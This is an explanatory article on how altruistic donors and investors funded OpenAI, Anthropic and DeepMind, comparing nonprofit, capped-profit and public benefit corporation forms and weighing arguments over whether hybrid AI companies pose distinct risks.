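# Altruistic funding of early-stage AI companies: the risks of mixing charitable and commercial aims

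## How altruistic money has reached AI companies

Since about 2010, altruistic donors have put large sums into young organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI), because they wanted the technology to turn out well. An altruistic donor here is a person or foundation whose stated aim in giving or investing is public benefit rather than financial return. Most of the money went to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They are also hybrid organisations, which claim an altruistic mission and take capital from private investors.

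Critics of this funding argue that mixing charitable and commercial aims is itself a risk, because money meant to make AI safer may have helped start the companies that now race to build it. Defenders reply that the founders would have found the money elsewhere, and that early donors gained some influence and, in some cases, large returns to spend on safety. Both sides argue mostly from a handful of transactions between the early 2010s and 2022, which were small by later standards. Anthropic's first two large funding rounds raised $704 million in total. When it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it raised more than $107 billion from the share sale and private placements combined, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

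### Legal forms

A nonprofit has no owners, and its donors hold no share in it. It can charge for its services and run a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus to the people who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for keeping a nonprofit to its purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015.

Charitable status keeps venture capital out, because an investor needs something to own. A prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a small nonprofit lab that publishes open-source models, if its leaders would drop its charitable status, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The leaders turned down the offer, which was more than 30 times the lab's annual budget.

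A nonprofit that wants investors' money can set up a company beneath itself. The company sells stakes, while the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint the company's board. OpenAI took this route in 2019 with a "capped-profit" arm. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, a hundredfold for the earliest, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. (OpenAI has since dropped the cap and restructured again.)

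A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that sells shares and can pay dividends like any other. However, its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's prospectus listing these three objectives. They have no fixed order of priority, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance them. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic remains a PBC after its listing.

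In an ordinary company, directors work for the benefit of the shareholders. The founders' mission has legal force only to the extent that they write it into the charter or a contract. DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, was an ordinary company when it first raised money from investors.

### Grants, shares and the rights that come with them

A grant is a gift, so the funder gets no share of later profits and, unless it negotiates one, no say in how the recipient runs itself. A grantmaker's influence comes from the terms of the grant. It can restrict the money to a project, pay in instalments, ask for reports, offer the prospect of renewal, or make a board seat part of the deal. A grant for "general support" is the least restrictive kind, since the recipient may spend it on anything within its purpose.

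Equity means shares in the ownership of a company. A shareholder has a claim on whatever the company pays out or sells for, and can usually vote for directors. When the company issues new shares to later investors, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it. This dilution matters a good deal for early backers of AI companies, which raise money often. A diluted holding can still be worth far more than its owner paid, but its votes count for less with each new issue.

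Ownership and control need not go together. Anthropic's current share structure, as Financial Express describes it, separates them in both directions:

- Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each along with a financial stake.
- Class N shares, mostly in the hands of strategic business partners, carry a financial stake and no ordinary vote.
- A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders, through a company they own together, 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no extra financial claim.
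- A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the board, again with no financial claim.

An investor can put billions into Anthropic without gaining any ordinary vote, while trustees who have invested nothing can choose most of the board. Votes would seem to be the most valuable part of an investment for a donor who cares more about the mission than the return, but early altruistic investors did not always get them.

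US tax law provides one more instrument, the program-related investment, in which a private foundation buys shares, makes a loan or guarantees a debt mainly for a charitable purpose and not to earn income. The sum counts towards the amount the foundation must pay out each year, and if the money comes back, the foundation must use it for charity again. The foundation can therefore hold a stake in a for-profit company and treat the purchase much like a grant. It can also make a grant to a company if the purpose is charitable and the foundation tracks the spending.

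Individuals who invest their own money face none of these tests. When a rich person with altruistic aims buys shares in an AI company, the paperwork looks the same as a venture capitalist's. The only differences are the investor's stated purpose and what later happens to the proceeds.

### The funders

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. It supplied much of the early money for AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

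The largest fortune close to the movement belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation, Good Ventures. A separate organisation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), researches and recommends grants, most of which Good Ventures has funded. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy started granting tens of millions of dollars for work on AI's risks and potential in 2015.

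Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, has long donated to AI safety and also invests in AI companies through his firm, Metaplanet.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time one of EA's most prominent donors. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after the misuse of client funds left it short of cash, and that a year later a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts related to fraud and conspiracy.

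Elon Musk differs somewhat from this group. He worried publicly about AI and in 2015 gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on AI risks, but he came to OpenAI as one of its founders.

### What they paid and what they received

Tallinn's stake in DeepMind is the earliest well-known case. He invested in the company's first years, before Google bought it. The amount he paid is not publicly established.

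OpenAI initially relied on donations. It received about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A third would be some $45 million, but Musk's gifts are more often reported as $38 million, or 28% of that total. Rounding may explain most of the difference. Musk received no shares, because a nonprofit has none to give. He later sued OpenAI, and the case reached a verdict in May 2026.

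The best-known grant came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures also lists the grant. If all three instalments fell within OpenAI's first four years or so, the grant made up a little over a fifth of the donations in that period. The money was for general support, but it was part of what Open Philanthropy called a partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took on oversight of safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this role rather than the money. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response.

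On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. At the end of 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic.

Anthropic was a for-profit company, so its backers could buy shares. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, the first large funding round. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a grantmaker, now Polaris Ventures) and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Dario Amodei welcomed them as "investors that support us in this mission". The round valued the company at $623 million, according to *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas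 183 miljardini* (2025), an article in the Estonian business daily Äripäev. The investors therefore bought about a fifth of Anthropic if that figure includes the new money, or about a sixth if it does not. Tallinn's own share is not public. He told Äripäev only that several later rounds had diluted it considerably.

The Series B was much larger, at $580 million. Anthropic said Bankman-Fried led the round, and the other investors were Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, both senior figures in his business group, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The round was announced on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022), but FTX had paid earlier. Unchained reports that, according to a motion FTX filed in its bankruptcy case, the FTX subsidiary Clifton Bay paid $500 million in October 2021. The American Bankruptcy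 Institute gives the same sum and year. Accounts that date the investment to 2022 use the date of the announcement. FTX's payment made up about 86% of the round, leaving about $80 million from everyone else.

The terms of FTX's investment are clearer than those of any other investor of the period. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, puts the stake at a reported 13.56% of the company. That implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion, six times the Series A figure from a few months before. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried seemed a good fit because he was enthusiastic about AI and cared about safety, but that there were enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. By January 2024 dilution had cut the holding to 7.84%, and FTX's bankruptcy estate then sold it.

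At least one later investment had an openly altruistic purpose. In 2024 Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, took an ownership stake in Anthropic with the explicit goal of maintaining ethical commitments, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. By then Amazon and Google had promised the company billions.

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Legal form at the time | Instrument | Amount | Rights obtained |
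|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | Ordinary company | Shares | No established figure | Ownership stake; terms not public |
| From 2015 | Elon Musk | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Gifts | $38 million as usually reported; about $45 million on the proportions in The Chronicle of Philanthropy | No ownership; a co-founder's place on the board until 2018 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, with money from Good Ventures | OpenAI | Nonprofit | Grant for general support | $30 million over three years, per Open Philanthropy | No ownership; one board seat and joint oversight of safety and governance work |
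| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, McClave, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Schmidt and others | Anthropic | PBC | Shares (Series A) | $124 million in all, per Anthropic | Ownership stakes; voting terms not public |
| October 2021 | FTX | Anthropic | PBC | Non-voting shares (Series B) | $500 million, per Unchained | A reported 13.56% of the company; no vote, no board seat |
| Announced April 2022 | Ellison, Singh, McClave, Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic | PBC | Shares (rest of Series B) | About $80 million, by subtraction from the total that Anthropic announced | Ownership stakes; voting terms not public |
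| 2024 | Omidyar Network | Anthropic | PBC | Ownership stake | Not public | Ownership stake; terms not public |

Private Equity Wire's *FTX CEO leads $580m Series B round Anthropic* describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, so the Series B rows show the legal form it had at the time of the round.

The phrase "grants to for-profit AI companies", which critics of this funding sometimes use, does not literally describe any of these rows. The gifts and the grant went to OpenAI, which was a nonprofit without investors when the donors committed the money, and the money that went to DeepMind and Anthropic bought shares. Open Philanthropy's grant comes closest to an exception. It ran for three years from 2017, and OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, so towards the end of the grant the recipient was a nonprofit in control of a company that took investment.

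The wording matters because a grant and an investment leave a donor in different positions. Open Philanthropy's grant gave it no claim on OpenAI's later value, so the grant itself gave it no financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. Anthropic's investors did have such a reason, whatever their other motives, but they could also hope to get their money back and give it away, which a grantmaker cannot.

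Larger sums did not bring funders more rights either. Open Philanthropy's $30 million came with a board seat. FTX paid almost seventeen times as much and got neither a seat nor a vote, because Amodei did not trust its founder enough to offer them. Bargaining and personal trust seem to have mattered more than the amount of money, at least while the organisations were small.

It is also uncertain how much of the Anthropic money was altruistic, because the company did not publish a breakdown of the $124 million it raised in its first large round. Kantrowitz writes that a number of effective altruists invested early in the company, and Tallinn and Moskovitz fit that description or come close to it. Schmidt gave Kantrowitz a more ordinary reason for investing. He said an investor has to decide on the people when there is no revenue, market or product to go on, and he thought Amodei was a brilliant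 scientist.

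## The case that hybrid AI companies are a distinct risk

Some critics of altruistic funding think that mixing charity and commerce in an AI company adds a danger that neither a normal company nor a normal charity would pose. This danger would come on top of the ordinary risks of funding an AI company, such as bad management or a dangerous product.

An early version of this argument appeared in 2022 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) had offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. One reader replied with a sketch of a critique that used Anthropic as its main example, and said a fuller version might follow.

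The commenter began by saying that very large sums were reaching very young organisations, possibly on a scale that no charitable field had seen. The nearest precedents the commenter could suggest were smaller cases in which strong nonprofits had lost their staff and methods to companies. The comparison with other charitable fields is hard to check, but the scale was certainly new for AI safety, since Anthropic's first two rounds were many times larger than Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

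The recipients also combined features of nonprofits and for-profits. The commenter thought they affected all recruiting and all new organisations in the movement around them. An effective altruist who might have started a charity could become a middle manager at an AI company instead. The commenter expected this to happen even if the companies behaved well.

Most of these effects would go unseen, since nobody keeps a list of the charities that people decided not to start or the criticisms they decided not to publish. This makes the claim plausible but also hard to test, because a lack of visible damage is about as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

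The argument depends mostly on the commenter's last premise, that a for-profit company with an altruistic story could do much more harm than a regular for-profit. The commenter feared this because the boundary between the two kinds of project is slippery and the incentives are hard to manage.

The commenter conceded that the companies could draw talented people towards the movement and give effective altruists a new route to influence, by letting them help lead the AI industry as well as study its risks. Investments also complicate the usual way of comparing charities, by the good they do per dollar spent. A donor who invests $10 million and later gets $10 million back has a net spend of zero, so any benefit makes the ratio infinite. The ratio therefore cannot be used to distinguish a very good investment from a mediocre one.

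The commenter also thought some worries about conflicts of interest were misplaced and even counterproductive, because effective altruists want people who closely share their aims to hold leadership positions. On this view, the personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed when it funded OpenAI might be an advantage.

The commenter then listed several conflicts of interest. They took funding from the people they were criticising, hoped to work on a for-profit language model project, and used tools that the companies could cut off. These disclosures are slightly awkward for the argument that money keeps people quiet, because the commenter had a lot to lose and spoke up anyway.

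### Why people trust nonprofits

The comment does not explain why an altruistic story would make a company worse. Lawyers and economists who study nonprofits have a theory that can explain this, although they developed it for charities, hospitals and nursing homes.

People often pay for things they cannot check. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of nursing care and foreign famine relief, where the donor does not see whether the food arrives. A company providing such services can quietly deliver less and pass the savings to its owners. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure, because a contract is of little use to a buyer who cannot tell whether the seller has kept it. He published the theory in 1980 and restated it more briefly in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981).

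Hansmann's answer to the problem is the non-distribution constraint, which bars managers from taking the surplus home. They therefore gain less by cutting corners, so people have some reason to trust them with work that nobody can inspect. *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Human Services* describes the nonprofit form, on this theory, as a "crude but effective consumer protection device". It is crude because it does not make managers competent or kind.

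AI safety fits the theory well. A donor who pays for safety work cannot easily tell how carefully a lab has done it, and most of the people the work should protect will never deal with the lab.

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned the idea into an economic model. In the model, even a completely self-interested founder may choose a legal form that limits how much they can take out, because the limit makes their promises more believable. Other people will then pay more, give more or work for less.

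A simplified version of the model goes as follows. A founder promises quality Q and delivers quality q, which buyers cannot verify before they pay a price P. Delivering q costs c(q). Falling short also bothers the founder, by an amount b for each missing unit of quality, whether from guilt or from fear for their reputation. The founder's payoff is

d × (P − c(q)) − b × (Q − q)

where d is what a dollar of surplus is worth to the founder. In an ordinary company, d equals 1. In a nonprofit it is lower, because the founder can enjoy a surplus only indirectly, through perks such as a nicer office or a lighter workload. Once buyers have paid, the founder raises quality until one more unit would cost b/d. A lower d therefore leads to higher quality, and buyers who understand this will pay a nonprofit more.

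As an invented example, suppose the promised quality is 5, delivering quality q costs q²/2, and b is 2. Buyers will pay 40 for full quality, and 10 less for each unit they expect to be missing. The nonprofit founder values surplus at half its face value, so d is 0.5.

| Legal form | Quality delivered | Price paid | Worth to the buyer | Founder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
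| Nonprofit | 4 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Nonprofit that drops the constraint after buyers have paid | 2 | 30 | 10 | 22 |

Of the first two rows, the nonprofit is the better choice for the founder. But a nonprofit founder gains less from a surplus, and so also tries less hard to keep costs down. Patrick Warren explains in a piece for SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions and organisations, that nonprofits make sense where the reduction in hidden quality-cutting outweighs the weaker effort to control costs.

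Glaeser and Shleifer's model covers donors as well as buyers. They found that unrestricted donations would go to nonprofits rather than companies even without tax advantages. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI fits this pattern.

### How trust can outlast the constraint

In the table's last row, the founder collects the money as a nonprofit, drops the constraint and then cuts quality. Supporters have paid 30 for something worth 10. Customers of the ordinary company get the same quality, but they expected it and paid 10. Under these conditions, a company with an altruistic past treats its supporters worse than an ordinary company would, as the commenter feared.

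The legal scholar Brian Galle has argued that hybrid legal forms weaken the commitment that nonprofit status provides. In the model, a hybrid's d lies between a nonprofit's and a company's, depending on how much of the surplus its owners and managers can take. OpenAI's original cap on profits was high. Investors who could earn up to 100 times their investment would have had much the same incentives as any other investors, except in the most successful outcomes.

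This need not harm supporters who know that d has risen, because they will expect less and pay less. The harm comes when people go on treating an organisation as they did under its old rules. OpenAI kept its name and mission when it created the capped-profit company in 2019. It announced the change, but someone who already trusted it as a nonprofit would have had few everyday reminders that its incentives were different.

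Anthropic never had the constraint, so any similar trust in it must come from its people, its stated mission and its ties to effective altruism. A comment on the forum post *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* suggests that many newcomers to AI safety felt positive about the company by default because of its association with the movement, but this is only one person's impression.

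Anthropic has hardly advertised the association, either. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, another forum post, argues that the company plays down real links. It quotes a Wired article in which Daniela Amodei called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told Wired that it was not a theme of the organisation. If the company does play down its links, its altruistic reputation rests more on its public talk of safety than on the movement's name, at least outside the movement.

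Even specialists have trouble classifying these organisations. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) lists Anthropic among "nonprofit enterprises", alongside OpenAI, IKEA and most hospitals and universities. Anthropic can pay dividends to its shareholders, so the label presumably refers to the trustees who can choose most of its board. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2026), the full article in the Columbia Law Review, treats the spread of such enterprises as a puzzle. Donors or job applicants who read "nonprofit" in the ordinary sense would expect a limit on profits that Anthropic does not have.

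The same model gives defenders of hybrids a good reply, because quality depends on b as well as d. If b were 5 instead of 2, the founder in the example would deliver everything they promised even in an ordinary company. A donor who backs founders for their sincerity is betting on a high b, as is anyone who wants people with shared aims in charge. But outsiders cannot observe b, and a founder who cares very little has every reason to claim otherwise. The constraint gives some protection whether the founder cares a lot or very little.

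A hybrid can also add other kinds of protection. In the model's terms, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets people whose d is close to zero choose most of the company's directors. But the founders and staff, not the trustees, run the company from day to day, and they hold shares.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* criticizes the theory of nonprofit trust, arguing that contract failure explains why donors prefer nonprofits but confuses the analysis when applied to customers. This distinction sensibly narrows the argument about AI companies. A business that buys access to Claude can judge how well Claude does the work, but donors and employees who take a job partly for the mission cannot judge safety as easily.

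*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) challenges this more directly, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. According to the article, comparing what nonprofit and company managers gain from cheating is a methodological mistake. The comparison might mislead because a manager with little to gain from cheating may also have little to lose. If the article is right, OpenAI's early supporters had less protection than they thought, and they lost less of it when OpenAI became a hybrid. They could still have trusted OpenAI too much, because that depends on what people believe about nonprofits, whether or not the belief is accurate.

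### Comparing hybrids with companies and nonprofits

A risk is distinct to hybrids only if it would be absent, or much smaller, in both ordinary companies and ordinary nonprofits. If the same money would do the same harm in either, the hybrid form is not the problem.

The most common complaint about this funding, that it speeds up dangerous technology, may well be right, but it applies to funding AI development in any legal form, so it doesn't show that hybrids are a distinct risk. With the $124 million that Anthropic raised in 2021, an ordinary company would have bought the same computers and paid the same engineers. A nonprofit can also do frontier research, as OpenAI did before 2019. A hybrid may find it easier than a nonprofit to raise the next billion, but an ordinary company can raise it too.

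The effect on careers is harder to classify. An ordinary company can attract people with high pay and shares, and a nonprofit can attract them with a purpose. A hybrid can offer all three, so it might hire someone who would refuse a normal technology company on moral grounds and could not afford to work for a charity. This makes a hybrid more attractive to recruits than an ordinary company or a nonprofit with the same budget, but the difference is one of degree.

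Charitable and commercial networks had also mixed before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Thiel was its lead donor at the time. A charity's contacts thus helped launch a frontier developer that was an ordinary company, so at least some of the harm that critics attribute to hybrids can happen without a hybrid.

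Silence among critics is also only partly specific to hybrids. Employees of any company may keep quiet to protect their jobs, and charities of every kind hesitate to offend their funders. A hybrid may make outsiders cautious too. The people best placed to criticise an AI company are often safety researchers, who may depend on grants from its shareholders or hope to work there themselves. They would have fewer such ties to an ordinary company. A nonprofit could create most of the same ties through grants and jobs, but not through shares.

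Misplaced trust is the strongest argument that hybrids are a distinct risk. People expect an ordinary company to pursue profit, so they read its promises with some suspicion. They trust a nonprofit more, and they have at least a partial legal reason to do so, because it cannot distribute profits to owners. Glaeser, writing about nonprofit governance, says only that this constraint helps nonprofits commit not to cheat donors, customers and workers "in some cases". But a nonprofit that betrays this trust has no shares to sell, which limits how large it can grow. EleutherAI had to pass up $100 million to keep its charitable status. A hybrid might enjoy a nonprofit's reputation while raising money on a company's scale, so mistakes about its incentives could matter far more.

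The size of this risk depends on how many people trust a hybrid company's promises too much. Ordinary companies also advertise good causes, and the public discounts much of what they say. If donors, staff and regulators discount a hybrid's promises to the same extent, hybrids pose very little additional risk. The published case for the risk relies more on theory than on measurements of what these people believed.

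### FTX and the altruistic founder

FTX is the best-known recent business to benefit from its founder's altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away. Alameda Research, the trading firm he started before FTX, drew many of its early employees from effective altruist circles.

The effective altruism movement came to see Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune as part of its future. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, set out this view in 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* in May 2022, six months before FTX went bankrupt. He had previously not known whether Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were flukes as donors. He wrote that FTX's growth was unusual, but that it would be a mistake to treat it as a "black swan" for the movement's funding, which he now expected to become considerably larger.

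Some people seem to have trusted Bankman-Fried because of his altruism. While FTX was collapsing, Charles He, a frequent contributor to the EA Forum, worried about less informed readers who trusted Bankman-Fried very highly, partly because of his ties to effective altruism. A participant in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum discussion from December 2025, had spoken to Bankman-Fried and recalled not wanting to insult him even after the crash, in case he returned to power. These recollections and impressions come from one community and do not show how many people trusted FTX for this reason.

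Other evidence suggests that an altruistic reputation did not stop everyone from thinking critically. An FTX charitable programme funded the prizes for the 2022 criticism contest, so FTX was paying people to find fault with the movement its founder supported. Dario Amodei took Bankman-Fried's money but kept him off Anthropic's board.

FTX is also an imperfect example of a hybrid. The altruistic mission belonged mainly to its founder, and FTX was legally an ordinary company with no duty to pursue it. The case is therefore useful for testing whether an altruistic story wins trust in business, but it has little bearing on public benefit corporations or capped-profit companies.

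It is also unclear whether most of the harm at FTX depended on altruism. The central wrong was the misuse of customers' money, and an openly selfish owner could have misused it in the same way. Many customers probably chose FTX because they wanted to trade cryptocurrency and found it convenient. Fraud is a crime whatever legal form a business takes, so the conviction is weak evidence about a lawful AI company whose managers slowly come to care more about revenue.

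An ordinary fraudulent exchange could have robbed its customers as thoroughly as FTX did, but FTX differed most in its effect on charities. One participant in the 2025 discussion estimated that the FTX Future Fund, the founder's grantmaking programme, had awarded roughly $150–200 million, and noted that some of the movement's organisations later returned money, either voluntarily or under a settlement. Another participant added that some grants had gone to bioscience firms and other recipients with no clear link to effective altruism. Charities that accepted the money had probably planned around it. They had also lent the founder some of their own credibility, and were left to explain why they had trusted him.

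## The case for funding them

People who have put altruistic money into AI companies argue that a few companies will build powerful AI whether or not altruists pay for it, and that backing one of them early gives an investor a say in how it behaves. They add that backers who are in no hurry for profits leave founders freer to put safety first, and that investors can give away any money they make.

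Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI rested mainly on the first two claims, because a grant produces no financial return for the funder to donate. Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic drew on all four.

### The few companies that matter

Open Philanthropy made the first claim on its page about the grant. It wanted close ties with organisations outside universities and government that openly aimed to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. By transformative AI, it meant AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2017 it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. A third, Vicarious, might have fitted too, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to tell.

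Open Philanthropy saw such organisations as essential because they could give safety researchers a good place to work, which would matter more if companies overtook universities in AI research. Their interest in safety research would also make it more respectable, and they would help to shape the policy debate if transformative AI ever looked close.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, has since made a stronger version of this argument. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said he thinks many AI companies simply want to win. He rejected the common view that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer to go slowly but speeds up because it fears the others. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, because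 the remaining companies would pick up the investment and much of the talent.

Karnofsky also thinks that a safety-minded company at the frontier can do things that nobody else can. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. If responsible behaviour helps it recruit, its rivals have a reason to behave better too. It can also tell the public what the newest models can do. This gives altruists a reason to invest even if they gain no say in the company, as long as they trust the founders.

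Karnofsky's description of a crowded race fits 2025 better than 2017, when Open Philanthropy could name only two or three organisations of the kind it wanted to work with. A single funder's decision may have mattered more then. By the time of the interview, Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded, so he had a large financial stake in the company he was defending.

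### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Because the case for the grant rested on the partnership rather than the money, its value depended largely on how Karnofsky used his board seat and weekly visits. He planned to argue for careful analysis of future policy problems, high-quality basic research, and work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He would encourage alignment research only as far as there was promising work to do.

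Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI into closer contact with people who studied the risks of AI, such as those at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Open Philanthropy also funded. In return, it expected to understand the field better, get to know leading researchers, and become a better judge of which safety work to support.

OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had not always agreed. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since published material closer to this second view, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement. It expected new disagreements to arise and saw this as an attraction, because arguing with people who shared its values but started from different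 assumptions might be productive.

Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why the grant was so much larger than its others in the field. It said that its full thinking would be prohibitively difficult to communicate, but it gave some reasons:

- It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.
- It thought AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years. In that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risks.
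- It found plans for ten or more years ahead very hard to make, so it preferred a relationship that would help it respond to many possible situations over any single line of research.
- It often hesitates to provide too much of an organisation's budget, but OpenAI had other large sources of money.

The first reason is expected value. Suppose the grant had a 1% chance of preventing harm worth $30 billion. The expected benefit would be $300 million, ten times the cost. But if the grant also had a 1% chance of causing harm on the same scale, the expected benefit would fall to zero. A small chance of a large effect is therefore a good reason to fund a company only if the funder has reason to think the effect is more likely to be good than bad. Open Philanthropy's page covers the possible benefits at length but hardly discusses how the grant might do harm, for example by speeding up AI development.

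The personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed between Karnofsky, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Paul Christiano make its judgement harder to assess. It based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fit "in large part" on the opinions of its technical advisers, and it discussed the grant with them. It does not say which advisers gave which opinion, but at least two of them, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI, which would receive the money. OpenAI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about the grant before publication.

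Open Philanthropy also spoke to other AI labs and safety organisations. It saw its informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage because they would make communication easier. Few people in 2017 knew much about both AI research and its long-term risks, so advisers without ties to any of these organisations may have been hard to find. Disclosing these ties let readers discount the advice, but it could not replace an outside opinion.

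### What came of the grant

Open Philanthropy planned to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to its own thinking or to OpenAI's actions, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how closely its own views on the risks matched those of OpenAI's leaders. It would review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years, when it would consider renewing it. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant force for reducing the risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it to become one.

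Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any of these reviews. A search of its website found none, and a search of its database found no later grant to OpenAI. The lack of a second grant could mean that OpenAI failed the test, or that it no longer needed a grant because it could raise money from investors after creating its capped-profit arm in 2019.

Only the second of the three questions has an obvious answer. OpenAI became one of the world's most important AI developers, as Open Philanthropy had thought it might.

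The best public evidence on the first question comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" on the board and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure how much more anyone could legally share, and added that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. Another person recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy researcher that the grant had led to good changes, which the researcher couldn't describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. Boards normally keep their discussions private, so nobody outside can point to a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was there.

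Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He also thought critics should judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. He called the question highly debatable and gave no example of a decision he had changed.

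In a 2023 forum discussion, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one participant suggested that the grant had been worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment. Another, Will Aldred, replied that the promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, spread over four years, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the amount would grow roughly 300-fold in four years, making the whole pledge less than a thousandth of OpenAI's 2027 level. The grant is also hard to credit for a promise OpenAI made almost two years after Karnofsky had left its board.

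### How long a board seat lasts

Karnofsky joined the board in March 2017 and resigned in the autumn of 2021, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. He cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, which would compete with OpenAI. Anthropic had announced its first large funding round that May, so he seems to have stayed on the board for several months after Anthropic became a funded rival. The potential conflict he cited arose from a family tie that Open Philanthropy had disclosed when it made the grant.

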